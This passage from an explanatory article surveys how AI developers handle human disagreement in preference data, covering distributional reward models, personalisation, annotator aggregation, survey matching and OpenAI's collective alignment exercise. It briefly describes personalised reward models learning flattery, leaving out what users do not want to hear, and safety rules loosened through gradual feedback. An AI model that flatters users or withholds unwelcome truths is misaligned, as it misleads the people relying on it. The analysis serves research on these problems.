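| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Normal curve, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Normal curve, Zhang and colleagues' training | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 over standard reward models, which is roughly the difference between the best distributional model and the best Bradley-Terry model in each column. But the standard models score below 0.5. The researchers took a small score gap from these models as the sign of a contested pair, when contested pairs actually tended to have slightly larger gaps. Nemotron, a large ready-made reward model, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, and would have scored 0.600, almost as good as the new method, if large gaps had been taken as the sign instead.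 This may be because pairs that nobody feels strongly about also have small gaps.

A score of 0.648 is also modest in practice. Suppose 15% of pairs are strongly contested, as in HelpSteer2, and a developer flags the 15% that look most contested. If the model's ratings of both kinds of pair follow normal curves with equal spread, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would really be contested. That is nearly twice the rate from picking at random, so the model could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but it can't replace those annotators. Zhang and colleagues' normal-curve model provided this extra information while predicting individual choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did.

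### Models fitted to one person

If a disagreement lasts and the consequences fall mainly on the user, a developer can try to learn what each user wants. One simple way is to add a personal term to a shared score:

$$r_i(y) = r_0(y) + w_i \cdot f(y)$$

Here r₀ is the score that everyone shares, f(y) represents features of the response such as length and warmth, and wᵢ measures how person i's tastes differ from the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreements, in which the researchers chose the features and how often people differed on them. Such tests show that a method can find two camps when the data contains them, but not how well it works with real people. PluriHarms provides better evidence, since people's earlier ratings predicted their later ones better than the average of everyone's ratings did.

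Personalising too readily turns random error into a profile. Suppose users as a whole split evenly between blunt and gentle answers, and one user has made n such choices, coded as +1 for blunt and −1 for gentle. If the choices are independent apart from the user's leaning, the best simple estimate of that leaning is the average of the n choices multiplied by

$$\frac{n\tau}{n\tau + 1 - \tau}$$

where τ is the persistent disagreement between users. After one choice, the multiplier is τ itself. If τ is 0.1, one click on a blunt answer should raise the estimated chance that the user will prefer the next blunt answer only from 50% to 55%, and it takes nine clicks for the user's own record to get half the weight. If τ is 0.6, nine clicks get 93% of the weight. A system that treats every click as a lasting preference assumes that τ is 1.

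More data doesn't remove the risk of flattery. A pooled reward model can also reward flattery, but other people's judgments limit it. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may like a response that confirms it, while most other annotators mark the response down. A model fitted to one person lacks that check. Such a model could also learn to keep recommending the Sieve of Eratosthenes to the annotator who was impressed by it.

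A partial remedy is to base the personal term only on features such as length, format and tone, and to keep accuracy in the shared score. But a brief answer still has to leave something out, and a system that has learned what pleases a user may leave out what that user doesn't want to hear.

### Models fitted to a group

A new user has no record, so a developer may want to start from the preferences of similar people. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how groups differ and what happens when a model learns from only one of them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person answered five questions about each of five AI responses to prompts about gender, which gave 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety training that was sometimes told to answer as a believer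 in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, so many were offensive.

Ali and colleagues report the group differences as percentages, such as men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages are differences in odds, and the last column shows roughly what they mean for a response on which the comparison group splits evenly.

| Group | Compared with | Judgment | Odds ratio | If 50% of the comparison group agree |
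|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Most of these differences are probably real. The researchers tested 70 group effects and found seven with p-values of about 0.01 or less, when chance alone would produce about 0.7.

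They then trained separate versions of seven small open models on the ratings of different groups. Versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and versions trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

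The results for emotional awareness are odd, because conservative and Black participants had found more of the original responses emotionally aware. People who approve of most responses may give a model fewer contrasts to learn from. The AI model GPT-4o-mini scored the results by its own standard, which may also favour one side. Ali and colleagues had two experts check 50 of its scores, with 85% agreement. The study shows that the choice of annotators changes a model slightly, but it doesn't show whether members of each group would prefer the model trained on their group's ratings or be better served by it.

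It also shows why fitting a model to a group invites stereotyping. People within each group often disagreed about toxicity, with alphas of only 0.33 to 0.44. If White participants split evenly on whether a response is emotionally aware, a system that assumed every Black user would say yes would be wrong about 41% of the time. It would also treat people differently by race before they had said what they wanted. Asking a new user whether they like short or detailed answers is more informative and less objectionable. Group data are more useful for checking whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

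### Five ways of handling the same ratings

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of turning the toxicity ratings into training data. About three people had rated each of the 1,761 responses on a five-point scale, and the raters differed on 85% of the responses.

| Training data | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | About three per response | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | One per response | −0.229 |
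| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | One per response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | One per response | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | One for roughly 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains meaningful information and that treating it as noise weakens training.

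But the versions evidently had different amounts of data. The version that kept all 5,475 toxicity ratings had about three times as many labels as the majority version, and the study doesn't report how many training pairs each version produced. The extra data probably explains little of the 53%, though, because averaging, like majority vote, left one label per response and still reduced toxicity 45% more. The poor result for unanimous ratings is much harder to interpret, since that version had only about 260 labelled responses.

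The success of averaging also weakens the conclusion about disagreement, because averaging settles a disagreement just as a vote does. A more likely problem is that majority vote works badly with three people and five possible ratings. If they choose 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority and the method picks one of the three at random. In such cases a vote is the same as taking one person's rating, which fits the similar results for those two versions. In a related test, reducing the five-point scale to agree or disagree and dropping neutral ratings cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198, which also suggests that discarding detail makes the results worse.

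The comparison is good evidence against majority votes in small panels. It is weaker evidence about preserving different views, because every version trained a model towards one goal, lower toxicity.

### Giving several views or asking a question

Some disagreements can be included in the answer itself. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A reward model that has to choose between them would keep only one date, but a good answer can give both in a sentence.

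In the study behind this example, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or unacceptable instead of choosing the best one. For each of 107 prompts, three people judged three responses. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. This shows how much information a forced choice can leave out, but it doesn't show that each response reflected a different cultural outlook. Participants accepted 65% of responses, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses acceptable to a majority.

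Giving several views works best when all of them are defensible and the user can take in more than one. It makes answers longer, and it misleads users when one of the views is wrong. Someone also has to decide which views to include.

When people disagree because the prompt leaves something out, the system can ask the user. Suppose the most likely reading of a prompt is right with probability p, and let L be the harm to the user from a wrong guess and c the burden of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile if (1 − p)L is greater than c. It is therefore likely to be worthwhile for a long research report, where a wrong guess wastes an hour, but not for a quick question about necklaces.

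Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges, which developers often use to test models, tend to mark down responses that ask clarifying questions. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The researchers also used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On six of these prompts, a model had asked for clarification, and its response lost on five of them.

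A judge that sees only one reply can't credit a clarifying question for improving the next reply. A developer who trains or selects models by such scores will therefore discourage them from asking. The same judges also favored one side on refusals. In 21 of the 50 prompts, the choice was whether to help or refuse, and the WildBench judge preferred the helpful response every time.

### Matching a population's answers

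Another option is to make a model's answers vary as much as people's do. A Pew survey asked Americans how high a priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. About 54% called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, and 8% a lower priority, while 4% were against it. A model matches this distribution if it gives each answer with the same probability. To train one, a developer minimises the cross-entropy

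$$-\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log Q(y \mid x)$$

where P is the share of people who give answer y to question x, and Q is the model's probability of giving it. The sum is smallest when Q equals P.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model with 1 billion parameters this way. On survey questions it hadn't seen, its average distance from the public's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Adjusting only the original model's confidence reduced the distance to 0.17. Training on one subject usually helped with others. For example, training on politics helped with questions about trust in institutions.

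The side effects were hard to predict. Training on surveys lowered the model's accuracy on most of the general-knowledge subjects that Jo reports. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised accuracy, but the model then cut off about one in three short stories and told jokes without their punchlines. Jo suggests that the model learned to stop early because the game-show answers were so short. Larger models might not have this problem.

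Even a model that matches the survey perfectly copies its errors and non-attitudes. Like the proportional rule, it doesn't give each user the answer that suits them. Jo's main use for such models is simulating how a population would respond, for example to a ballot measure. A chatbot asked about education spending would do better to report the four percentages than to state one of the four opinions at random.

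### Public input on OpenAI's rules

Developers can also use disagreement to revise the written rules for a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The researchers had picked prompts on which sensible people might differ. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

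People agreed with this AI ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the document itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules.

To turn the gaps into proposals, OpenAI used an automated process and a researcher who read the responses. Only the researcher noticed that people would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

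According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, a secondary summary, OpenAI clarified what the rules allow in political discussion. It deferred a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, pending more research and product work. It declined to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

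The exercise dealt more with disagreement between the public and OpenAI than with disagreement among the public. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left conflicts between participants to future research. The result was still one set of default rules, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It did release the data, so other researchers can study the conflicts that the new rules leave out.

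### Criteria written by the crowd

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same exercise to record why people preferred one response to another. Participants ranked the responses to a prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The cleaned dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. For the core version, a language model merged similar criteria and kept up to four that people rated highly and that seemed compatible, with human review.

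In the full version, a response's score depends on which criteria it meets. Each criterion is weighted by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One person who writes a criterion and gives it a 10 therefore has as much influence as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5. In the core version, the score is the share of criteria that the response meets.

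To test the scores, 982 people ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. Some had taken part in the first study and others were new. Both versions predicted just over 60% of individual choices between two responses. They predicted the crowd's overall ranking better: the full version got 75% of pairs right and the core version got 76%. Individual differences partly cancel out in an average, so a crowd's ranking is easier to predict than one person's.

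The test may have favoured the criteria, because a language model had rewritten one of the three responses to meet more of them. On the original, more varied responses, the figures for the crowd's ranking were only 61% and 58%, even though the participants had rated the criteria after seeing those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses differ too much for a direct comparison.

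The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, but a test against the crowd's ranking doesn't measure what a minority loses. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes a clear moral objection to discrimination and a tone that neither scolds nor applauds, both of which had positive average ratings. The core version omits both, and so leaves out the question of whether a chatbot should pass moral judgment on its user. It keeps the legal warning, the challenge to stereotypes, the business case for hiring women and the rule against encouraging men-only job adverts.

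The core version doesn't always avoid contradictions either. When a parent asked for help explaining the family's beliefs about being gay, its criteria included both expressing no personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The second is a moral opinion, even though many people hold it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

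These criteria are more useful for examining a disagreement than for training a model to score well. A developer can remove a disputed criterion and check whether the ranking of two models changes, which isn't possible with clicks alone. A model trained on the scores could learn to write long answers that tick off every criterion.

### Where one policy has to hold

Personal settings and multiple views don't help when an answer affects people other than the user, as with the fake reviews of a café. Personalised safety rules would also be easy to exploit, because someone who wanted dangerous help could give feedback that gradually loosened their own restrictions.

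Personalisation therefore needs outer limits that are the same for everyone. OpenAI says it offers custom personalities within such limits, and that public input is less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. Distributional reward models could help developers find requests that need a common rule, but they can't determine what that rule should be.

People also disagree about which matters belong inside the limits. Participants in OpenAI's exercise supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which treats it as a private matter. OpenAI noted that participants had judged such responses in isolation, without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally reliant on a chatbot. If those risks are real, erotica isn't purely private, and a developer can't settle the question by giving each user a setting.
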